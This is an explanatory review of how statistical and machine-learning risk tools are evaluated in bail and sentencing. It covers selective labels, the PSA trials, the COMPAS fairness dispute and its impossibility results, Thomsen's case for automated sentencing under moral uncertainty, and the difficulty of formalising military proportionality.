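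We also can't tell from the records how the people the judge jailed would have behaved if released, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. They may differ from released defendants with the same file, because the judge may have seen something that the file doesn't contain, so assuming that both groups would behave alike can give the wrong risk. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60 who seem steady, and police rearrest 12 of them. The judge jails the other 40, who seem volatile, and 20 of them would have been rearrested if released. Releasing all 100 would therefore lead to 32 rearrests, but someone who applied the released group's 20% rearrest rate to everyone would predict only 20.

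*Man and machine* describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) that used this repair to assess a sentencing tool in Virginia. They estimated that following the tool's advice would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. The review treats the result as tentative.

Judges may also have aims that the score ignores, which economists call omitted payoffs. A judge might release a risky defendant because jail would put that person out of work or leave children without a parent. At sentencing, judges also consider what punishment the offence deserves. A researcher who grades judges only on rearrests will record some deliberate choices as mistakes.

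### Comparing a model with judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to address both problems using bail cases from New York City. Bail suited them because New York law confined judges to a fairly narrow question about what the defendant would do if released, which left less room for other aims than sentencing does. The "crime" in their main results was mostly failure to appear in court.

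To deal with the missing outcomes for jailed defendants, the researchers relied on the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Since both see similar people, the researchers can let the model pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the crimes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom the strict judge released. This comparison uses only recorded behaviour. There were no such records for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers repeated their simulations under a range of assumptions about what those defendants would have done.

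"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using a machine-learning model for bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more crime. Choosing a point between these options means choosing a cost ratio between jail and crime. But either option would improve on the judges' decisions for anyone who counts both as bad, however they weigh one against the other. This is strong evidence for making the objective explicit. The simulated gains extended to violent crime, and the model could achieve them while also reducing racial disparities in who was jailed.

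The judges' decisions also suggest that they differed in more than their values. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk. If they had differed from lenient judges only in having a lower threshold, they would have jailed everyone the lenient judges jailed and then the next riskiest defendants. *Man and machine* adds that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people charged with something minor, and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their inconsistency from case to case.

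Omitted payoffs are still the main reason for doubt. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether judges might have been sparing people who had jobs or were married, and the gains remained. But they couldn't test for aims that don't show up in the data. *Man and machine* reports a later analysis of the same data by Rambachan (2024), who made weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model take over the decisions where those mistakes occur does better than leaving judges alone, but whether letting it take over every decision does better depends on what the policymaker values.

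### A bail tool in the hands of a judge

Those studies simulate a model that decides by itself, but in practice a judge usually sees a score and then decides. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the best-studied scores of this kind. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions give it to judges. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or sex. It produces two scores from one to six, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime.

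The scores contain no cost ratio. Each jurisdiction writes its own "decision-making framework" to turn the scores into a recommendation, based on its resources and its tolerance for misconduct. Two counties can therefore make opposite recommendations for defendants with the same scores.

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. A false positive means requiring cash from someone who would have behaved without it, though some of those people pay and go home.

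Randomisation partly solves the selective labels problem, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave if released on a signature bond. The researchers can count how many of these people the judge released on such a bond. If the groups are the same size and the count is ten higher in the PSA group, then ten fewer harmless people in that group faced cash bail. The researchers can therefore work out how the PSA changes the number of false positives, even though nobody can observe the total.

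The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. None of the error rates changed significantly. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men with high scores.

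Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether following the PSA automatically would be better than letting the judge decide without it. The PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, so the answer could depend on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. For missed court dates, the judge did better if a false positive was at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For violent crime, the judge did better if it was at least 0.35 times as bad, so even someone who thinks that failing to stop a violent offender is twice as bad as needless cash bail should prefer the judge. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the PSA did not do better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. For white defendants and for women, the results on missed court dates and new crimes were inconclusive.

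The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it also needlessly required cash bail more often than the judge did. Much more capable models have come out since, so this result is weak evidence of what a current one would do.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed and mostly weaker. *Man and machine* describes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and others (2019), which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, the risk tool's influence on judges declined over time, which counts against the common worry that judges will come to follow scores blindly.

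Judges can also improve on a score by overriding it. A study of 62 judges by Angelova and others (2025), also covered in the review, found that a minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did not predict misconduct particularly well.

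A score can also affect decisions in ways its designers didn't intend. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment with invented cases in which researchers gave some judges an estimate of the defendant's likelihood of reoffending. The estimate reduced the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%.

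### Counting what bail prevents

The threshold formula uses only p, the risk if the court releases the defendant. Like a ranking by need, it ignores how much difference the intervention would make. Two defendants can both have a 30% risk of rearrest after release, but cash bail might reduce that risk to 5% for one and not change it for the other.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose replacing risk scores with scores that take both outcomes into account. With two decisions and two outcomes, there are four types of defendant:

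| Type | Rearrested if released without bail? | Rearrested if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A defendant might belong to the "backlash" type if a few weeks in jail would make them lose their job and home. A risk score groups "preventable" defendants with "hopeless" ones, because both would be rearrested after release, and groups "safe" defendants with "backlash" ones.

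The proposal also lets a utility function include what would have happened under a different decision. Suppose the court imposes cash bail on two people and neither is rearrested. Without bail, the "preventable" person would have been rearrested and the "safe" person would not. An ordinary utility function depends only on the decision and the actual outcome, so it gives both cases the same value. Imai and colleagues add a term for the counterfactual outcome, which they describe as regret. This term can lower the value of bail in the safe case, because bail achieved nothing there.

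Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, or even how common each type is. Suppose the rearrest rate would be 30% if everyone went free and 20% if everyone got bail. Those rates fit a population that is 70% safe, 10% preventable and 20% hopeless, but they also fit one that is 50% safe, 30% preventable and 20% backlash. Bail provokes no one to commit a crime in the first population, but it provokes 20% of defendants in the second.

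To get round this, Imai and colleagues assume that utility is additive:

utility of a decision = value of what happens under it + value of what would have happened under the alternative

Because each term depends on only one outcome, the average utility depends only on the two rearrest rates, so it is the same for both mixtures. Koch and Imai had already proved that no weaker assumption is enough.

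An additive utility function limits which values people can express. It must assign the same regret to needless bail whether the defendant then stays out of trouble or commits a crime. Someone might think needless bail is much worse if it drives a person to a crime they would not otherwise have committed, but an additive function can't give that combination an extra penalty.

### How the verdict in Utah depends on the utilities

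Imai and colleagues applied the method to a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The trial randomised whether a defendant's file included the PSA. Utah judges make the first bail decision without a hearing, using the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and the defendant's criminal record.

The researchers obtained the same documents and used a language model to condense the officers' accounts into a form they could analyse. They needed the accounts because their method assumes that, among cases where the judge knew the same things, the judge's decision is unrelated to how the defendant would behave. This assumption would be hard to defend if the judge had met the defendant, but it is plausible in Utah as long as the condensed accounts retain whatever influenced the judge.

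Utah's judges were harsher than the PSA recommended, while Dane County's were more lenient. In the Utah trial, seeing the PSA clearly affected judges' decisions. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see it, and 23.6% when they did. Even then, they often required cash where the PSA recommended release. Such cases made up 46.1% of the total, compared with 52.7% when judges didn't see the PSA.

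Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on the utilities. Imai and colleagues set the cost of a crime by a released defendant at 1 and varied three other numbers:

- c is the cost of imposing cash bail, from 0 to 1.
- k is the cost of a crime by someone given bail, also from 0 to 1.
- r is the regret over imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. They tried 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

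Because the terms can't interact, releasing a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble on bail also carries a regret of r × k, even though the release does no harm.

If p₀ is a defendant's risk of rearrest after release and p₁ is the risk with bail, these values imply the following rule:

impose bail if p₀ − k × p₁ > (c + r × (1 − k)) / (1 + r)

When k and r are both 0, the inequality becomes p₀ > c, an ordinary risk threshold. Relying on a risk score therefore amounts to giving no weight to crimes by people on bail. When k is 1, the left side is p₀ − p₁, the amount by which bail reduces risk.

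Take the two defendants with a 30% risk after release, and set c at 0.2. Bail reduces the risk to 5% for defendant A and leaves it at 30% for defendant B:

| k | r | Threshold | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30, so bail | 0.30, so bail |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.30, so release | 0.30, so release |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25, so bail | 0, so release |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25, so bail | 0, so release |

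The rule distinguishes A from B only when crimes on bail count. Regret raises the threshold, which favours release, when c + k is less than 1, and lowers it when c + k is more than 1.

The Utah results depend on all three numbers. A higher cost of bail widens the range of values for which showing judges the PSA is better, because judges who saw it released more people. Raising regret from 0 to 0.1 also tends to widen the range, but the effect fades at higher levels, where regret over release also grows. The range generally widens as crimes on bail count for more, except that it narrows for violent crime when there is no regret.

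The researchers also looked for the best simple rule, a decision tree that asks at most two questions about each defendant. For some values, the rule would impose cash bail less often than Utah's judges do, and for others more often. When the outcome was missed court dates and regret was set at 0.1, the rule recommended much less cash bail once dates missed by people on bail counted as a cost.

Imai and colleagues chose these values themselves to illustrate the method, and nobody has yet built a triage score for a court. The analysis also reduces the four options open to Utah judges (release, low bail, high bail and detention without bail) to two. With two options and two outcomes, as the paper acknowledges, any additive utility with regret is equivalent to some ordinary utility without it. So in this analysis, regret gives people another way to think about utility, but it doesn't allow any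 decision rule that ordinary utility would rule out. The equivalence fails with three or more options. Counting what happens after bail matters even with two options, because a risk score can't distinguish defendant A from defendant B.

### What the law allows

The European Union has restricted some crime predictions without setting a cost ratio. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of relevant characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable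 facts. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Act classes police tools as "high-risk" if they assess the risk of reoffending on broader grounds or assess past criminal behaviour. It permits these tools but imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A score like the PSA, which draws on a criminal record and leaves the decision to a judge, seems closer to this class than to the banned one. That could change if a judge followed the score almost automatically.

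The United States has no comparable federal ban. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing if it came with written warnings about its limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but they may use it to help set the terms of probation, which is close to what Philadelphia did with its forecasts.

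## Competing standards of fairness and competing purposes of punishment

The commercial score in *Loomis* was COMPAS, which Northpointe sold to courts in many states. In May 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that it was equally predictive for Black and white defendants. Both cited correct figures but used different standards of fairness, and researchers soon proved that a score can almost never meet both standards.

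### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend:

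| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Three rates from this table matter for the dispute:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend but got a medium or high score. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488).
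- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who reoffended but got a low score. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a medium or high score who went on to reoffend. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rates, and Northpointe based its defence on the third. A medium or high score meant nearly the same thing to a judge whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

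ProPublica replied that this was true but reflected only the judge's perspective. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a score that could keep them in jail. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still biased from the defendant's.

ProPublica also pointed out that COMPAS had put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, though only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, though 39% did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of people above a cut-off depends on where officials set it, and anyone who thinks a missed crime is worse than a false alarm will want to flag more people than reoffend. But even when the reporters used a stricter cut-off, counting only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants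 were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset contained too large a share of reoffenders, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

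### Why the standards conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the gap in error rates follows from the two groups' different rates of reoffending and the equal predictive values that Northpointe was defending. To prove this, let N be the number of people in a group and p its base rate, the share who reoffend.

1. The group contains p × N people who reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so the number of true positives is TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N.
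2. By definition, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The group contains (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend, so FPR = FP / [(1 − p) × N].

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate. So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives.

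Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 300 people, and that half of group A reoffends but only 30% of group B:

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Reoffend and flagged (70%) | 105 | 63 |
| All flagged, so that 60% reoffend | 175 | 105 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 70 | 42 |
| Do not reoffend | 150 | 210 |
| **False positive rate** | **70/150 = 47%** | **42/210 = 20%** |

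Officials could require a false positive rate of 20% for both groups and keep the PPV at 0.6. Under the formula, the tool would then miss 70% of the reoffenders in group A (its FNR) and 30% in the other group.

The same formula roughly shows how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. If white defendants had kept their own reoffending rate of 39% but had the PPV and FNR of Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, much closer to their actual 23% than to the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap therefore follows from the recorded base rates, though the calculation does not show whether those records are accurate.

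COMPAS produces scores, and the choice of a cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so one might hope that the conflict disappears when nobody applies a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They treat each score as a probability and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 40%, 40% reoffend.
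- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. To see why, let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. Rearranged, this is:

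p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, so p must be too. The only exception is when x is 1, in which case y must be 0 and the score has identified every reoffender with certainty.

Neither exception is much use to a court. Nobody can predict crime perfectly, and equal base rates only make it possible to meet the conditions. One way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, from which a judge learns nothing about any individual. Approximate fairness doesn't help much either, because Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any way of assigning risks, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software.

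### Are equal error rates the right aim?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, see no reason to regret the incompatibility these results show, because they think equal error rates were never worth having. In their view, a court should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone.

In a hypothetical case, a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 40%. Group A has 50 people with a 60% risk and 50 with a 20% risk. Group B has 20 people with a 60% risk and 80 with a 20% risk. Of the 60 people in group A who would not have reoffended, the court detains 20, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B it detains 8 of 72, a rate of 11%. The rates differ even though the court treats everyone with the same risk in the same way.

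Now suppose that the police arrest another 150 low-risk people from group A, and that the court releases them all. Group A now has 180 people who would not reoffend, and its false positive rate falls to 11%. The two groups' rates are now equal, but the same 20 harmless people are still in jail. A false positive rate depends on who else is in the group, so it can be a poor guide to how a court treats any particular defendant.

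The court would need a different threshold for each race to equalise the rates by changing its decisions. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the effects of doing this in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict violent crime, using records of 3,377 defendants, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of them. Under equal false positive rates, released defendants would commit about 7% more violent crime than under a single threshold, and about 14% of the people in jail would have been released under a single threshold. Detaining equal shares of Black and white defendants would lead to 9% more violent crime than a single threshold.

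Corbett-Davies and Goel add that releasing more high-risk defendants from one group would probably endanger mainly other members of that group, because most violent offenders know their victims and most violent crime is between people of the same race.

The single threshold has a drawback too. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures are 32% and 14%. Their measure of utility includes only the immediate effects of each decision, so it leaves out any long-term damage this difference does to families, neighbourhoods or trust in the courts.

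The argument for one threshold also depends on risk estimates being equally accurate for everyone. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same minor drug offence, a model trained on arrests will overstate Black defendants' risk, and the same threshold will be stricter for them. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede this and see no easy solution. They suggest predicting violent offences, for which the records are probably less distorted. They also accept that detention might do more social harm in one group than in another, which could justify different thresholds.

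Northpointe's standard, calibration, does not rule out discrimination either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In their example, 20% of defendants of each race reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. The official uses criminal records to assign each Black defendant a risk of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and assigns them all 20%. The scores are calibrated for both races, yet the official detains the Black defendants rated at 40% and no white defendants.

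Leaving out sensitive characteristics does not help either. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that ignored sex would detain some women while releasing men who were more dangerous. Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

I.e. no single statistic settles whether a tool is fair. The case against forcing error rates to be equal seems strong to the extent that the risk estimates are sound, but it is not a case against measuring them, because they show which group bears more of the mistakes. How much that matters depends on what happens to the people with high scores. Chouldechova works this out for a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalty differs between the groups by:

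(long penalty − short penalty) × (difference in false positive rates)

The COMPAS false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points, so if a high score added ten months to a penalty, harmless Black defendants would serve an average of 2.1 months more than harmless white defendants. If it added one month, the difference would be about six days. A government can therefore reduce the burden without changing the score, by making the consequences of a high score milder. If a high score led to help instead of jail, a false positive might even be an advantage.

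### Purposes that the law does not rank

Everyone in the COMPAS dispute assumed that a defendant's risk was the right thing to ask about. That is reasonable for bail, but a judge who sentences a convicted offender has other aims as well. Section 57 of England's *Sentencing Act 2020* requires courts to "have regard to" five purposes when they sentence adults:

- punishing offenders
- reducing crime, including by deterrence
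- reforming and rehabilitating offenders
- protecting the public (since March 2026, "including victims of crime")
- having offenders make reparation to the people they harmed

The section doesn't rank the five purposes or provide a rule for when they conflict. American federal law is similar. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Sentencing Factors* lists four purposes from 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a): just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public, and training or treatment for the offender. The sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to meet them. This limits the total punishment but doesn't rank the purposes.

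The purposes of punishment are often incompatible, according to the Scottish Sentencing Council's *Principles and purposes of sentencing in Scotland and other jurisdictions*, and two judges might choose different ones for the same case. Some legal scholars think one overarching purpose would help resolve these conflicts.

Take an invented offender, a 22-year-old man with a heroin addiction who broke into a closed shop and stole goods worth £400. He has five earlier convictions for theft, and a risk tool gives him a 70% chance of reoffending within two years. Someone who cared about only one purpose might reason as follows:

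| Purpose | Reasoning | Sentence | What the 70% contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | The harm was modest, and addiction reduces his blame | 4 months in prison | Nothing |
| Public protection | He can't break into shops while he is locked up | 2 years in prison | The main reason for the sentence |
| Rehabilitation | His addiction drives the thefts, and prison would disrupt treatment | 12 months of drug treatment in the community | A sign that he needs help, but not that treatment would work |

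The risk score is central to protecting the public, but it has no bearing on what the defendant deserves for this burglary. For rehabilitation, the court needs to know how much treatment would lower his risk, which the score doesn't measure. The same gap between need and benefit arose with housing and bail. The score also doesn't show whether his sentence would deter others or how he could make amends to the shopkeeper.

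Some facts about a defendant can support either a lighter sentence or a heavier one. Youth is often a reason for leniency, because people tend to blame the young less. But ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high COMPAS score, after allowing for their criminal records and other factors. A judge who gives a 22-year-old man a longer sentence because of his score may be punishing him partly for his age.

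Other parts of English law narrow the choice. Courts must normally follow sentencing guidelines, and must judge how serious an offence is by the offender's culpability and the harm. A prison sentence must generally be the shortest that matches that seriousness, so a judge would struggle to justify two years based on a forecast. Under the *Sentencing Act 2026*, courts must also suspend most prison sentences of 12 months or less, so the man would probably not serve the four months unless, for example, he had broken into the shop while under a community order. Under these rules, the maximum sentence depends a good deal on retribution, but the rules don't specify how to weigh the five purposes below that maximum.

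### Weighing theories of punishment by their probability

A program that set sentences by itself would have to be built on some view of what punishment is for. Thomsen (2020) argues in *Iudicium ex Machinae* that such a program would be morally permissible in principle and would probably come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.

Thomsen would have people write a theory of just punishment directly into the program rather than train a model on past cases. Machine learning works when the right answers for the training examples are known, and Thomsen thinks that courts have punished many people too harshly, so a model trained on their sentences would reproduce the injustice more consistently. Correcting the old sentences first would take a theory of just punishment, which is what the model was supposed to find. Judges would still decide matters such as whether there were mitigating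 circumstances, and prosecutors would still choose the charge. The program would then weigh the factors, which people do badly when there are many.

On this account, the usual complaints about opacity and bias apply equally to a judge who follows the same theory. If the theory is complicated, the judge's reasoning will be hard to follow too, and nobody can inspect a judge's mind to check that the theory was applied. This seems right for a program built to follow such a theory, but it doesn't defend a tool like COMPAS.

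The harder problem is that philosophers disagree about which theory is correct. Occasionally one sentence will be at least as good as every alternative on all the plausible theories, but Thomsen expects this to be rare. Suppose a judge is 55% confident in consequentialism, under which acts are right or wrong depending on their results, and 45% confident in a deontological theory, under which some acts are wrong even when their results are good. Sentence S1 is very slightly better than S2 on the first theory and morally horrendous on the second. Following the most likely theory would mean choosing S1, but most people would say that the judge should choose S2.

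Thomsen's solution is to maximise expected moral choiceworthiness, a method that philosophers have developed for decisions under moral uncertainty:

expected choiceworthiness of a sentence = sum over all theories of (probability that the theory is true × value of the sentence according to that theory)

With invented values, the judge's choice looks like this:

| | Consequentialism (55%) | Deontology (45%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
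|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 10 | −100 | 5.5 − 45 = −39.5 |
| S2 | 9 | 0 | 4.95 + 0 = 4.95 |

S2 wins easily. But the result depends on putting both theories on a common scale, and neither theory supplies one. If the deontological values are −1 and 0 instead of −100 and 0, that theory still ranks S2 higher, but S1 now wins with an overall score of 5.05. The numbers have to represent how bad a violation of someone's rights is compared with a slightly worse result, and the two theories differ on this. Thomsen acknowledges that the method faces important theoretical challenges and doesn't try to defend it against them.

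It might seem that sentencing avoids this difficulty, since prison terms come in days whatever the theory. Thomsen gives an example with three theories. The first has a 45% chance of being true and recommends 30 days in prison, the second has a 30% chance and recommends 180, and the third has a 25% chance and recommends 135. The weighted average is:

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days

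Thomsen says that this average presupposes that every theory counts deviations from its recommendation "linearly and equally". That isn't quite right. If each day of deviation is equally bad, the best sentence is the weighted median, which is 135 days. The average is best when the badness grows with the square of the deviation. Many theories also treat excessive punishment as worse than excessive leniency, as Thomsen notes, and this changes the answer again:

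| How every theory counts a deviation | Best sentence |
|---|---|
| By its square | 101 days |
| Each day equally, in either direction | 135 days |
| Each day too many as twice as bad as each day too few | 30 days |

All three rows use the same probabilities and recommendations, so a shared unit for the sentences isn't enough. The program's designers also need a shared measure of how bad it is to depart from the right sentence, and their choice of measure could move the result from one month to more than four.

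In the heroin user's case, nobody can average four months in prison, two years in prison and a course of drug treatment without first deciding how much treatment is as severe as a month in prison. The method also assumes that at most one of the theories is true, whereas section 57 treats its five purposes as aims that a court should pursue together. A judge could be certain that all five matter and still not know how to trade them off, in which case there would be no probabilities to use as weights.

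### Why Thomsen still doubts that we should try

Thomsen's main worry is that politics would make a sentencing program too harsh. In some countries, sentences have been getting harsher for decades, partly because politicians appeal to a public that wants severe punishment and knows little about it. Judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. A program developed under the same political pressure would probably be at least as harsh as the present law, with no judge to soften it. Thomsen compares society to a professor who ought to agree to review a paper but knows that, if she does, she won't deliver the review on time. Thomsen concludes that, although a good program would be better than judges, "it may well be that we are obligated to not even try" because we would probably build a harsh one.

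The evidence on judges is too mixed to fully support this argument. Utah's judges were harsher than the PSA recommended, and the Virginia study described in *Man and machine* estimated that following a risk tool would have shortened sentences. England's presumption in favour of suspending short sentences also shows that a legislature can move towards leniency. Thomsen says that the claims about populism hold only in some societies. Where they hold, automation would make it easier to raise punishments, because a government would only have to change the program's numbers for every court to apply longer sentences the next day.

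## Weighing military advantage against civilian lives

A commander planning an attack has only two things to compare, the likely harm to civilians and the likely military gain, while a sentencing judge has to balance several purposes with no ranking of them. But the commander may have just minutes to make the comparison.

Provost and Wijenayake give an example in *Collateral kids*. After months of work, intelligence officers have traced the leader of an armed group to an isolated house. Infrared pictures from a drone show eight people inside, and the drone has missiles ready to fire. The leader is a lawful target. Some of the others are probably bodyguards, but without conclusive evidence the commander must presume that all seven others are civilians. The commander must then judge whether seven civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of killing the leader.

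### The rule and the reasonable commander

The proportionality rule comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, combined, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but both accept the rule as customary law.

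Article 57 adds duties that apply before that comparison. Planners must do what they can to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. Many lawyers therefore treat proportionality as a last check on the harm that remains after every feasible precaution.

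Courts judge the decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A commander who had good grounds to think a house held only fighters has not broken the proportionality rule if a family turns out to have been inside. A commander who attacked expecting to kill 20 civilians for a trivial military gain has broken it even if the bomb fails to explode.

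This standard leaves room for disagreement. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international war crimes tribunal. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh military advantage and harm to civilians differently, and that even commanders with different backgrounds would not always agree in close cases.

### Why the rule is hard to turn into a formula

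Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit. Planners can count civilian deaths and destroyed buildings, but military advantage consists of things like ground gained, a broken supply line or a dead enemy leader. Some philosophers think the two are incomparable, though the law assumes that a commander can at least recognise when the harm is clearly excessive relative to the advantage.

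Lawyers also dispute what counts as military advantage and what counts as civilian harm. When Australia and New Zealand ratified the Protocol, they declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. On that reading, a commander could weigh soldiers' lives saved against civilian lives lost, which many specialists in the law of war reject. As for civilian harm, bombing a power station might kill hospital patients miles away, but the American software that estimates such harm often omits these indirect effects, and even secondary explosions. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), one of the few detailed studies of what counts as civilian harm, concludes that precise parameters are difficult to set but that commanders can still make the judgement in practice.

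Developers also have no set of correct answers to train a system on. A bail tool can at least learn from records of rearrest, however flawed, but records of what happened after an air strike don't show whether it was proportionate, because the rule concerns what the commander had reason to expect. Developers would need a large collection of agreed verdicts, and courts have produced very few. In 2013, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal found that Bosnian Croat forces had acted disproportionately in destroying the Old Bridge at Mostar, partly because of its symbolic value. In 2017, the appeal judges overturned the conviction for destroying it because the bridge had been a military target.

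Surveys could provide more verdicts. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) describes an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their answers varied with legally relevant facts, which suggests that expert judgement isn't arbitrary. But a model trained on such answers would learn what a group of lawyers think about invented cases, and its developers would still have to decide what to do when the lawyers disagree.

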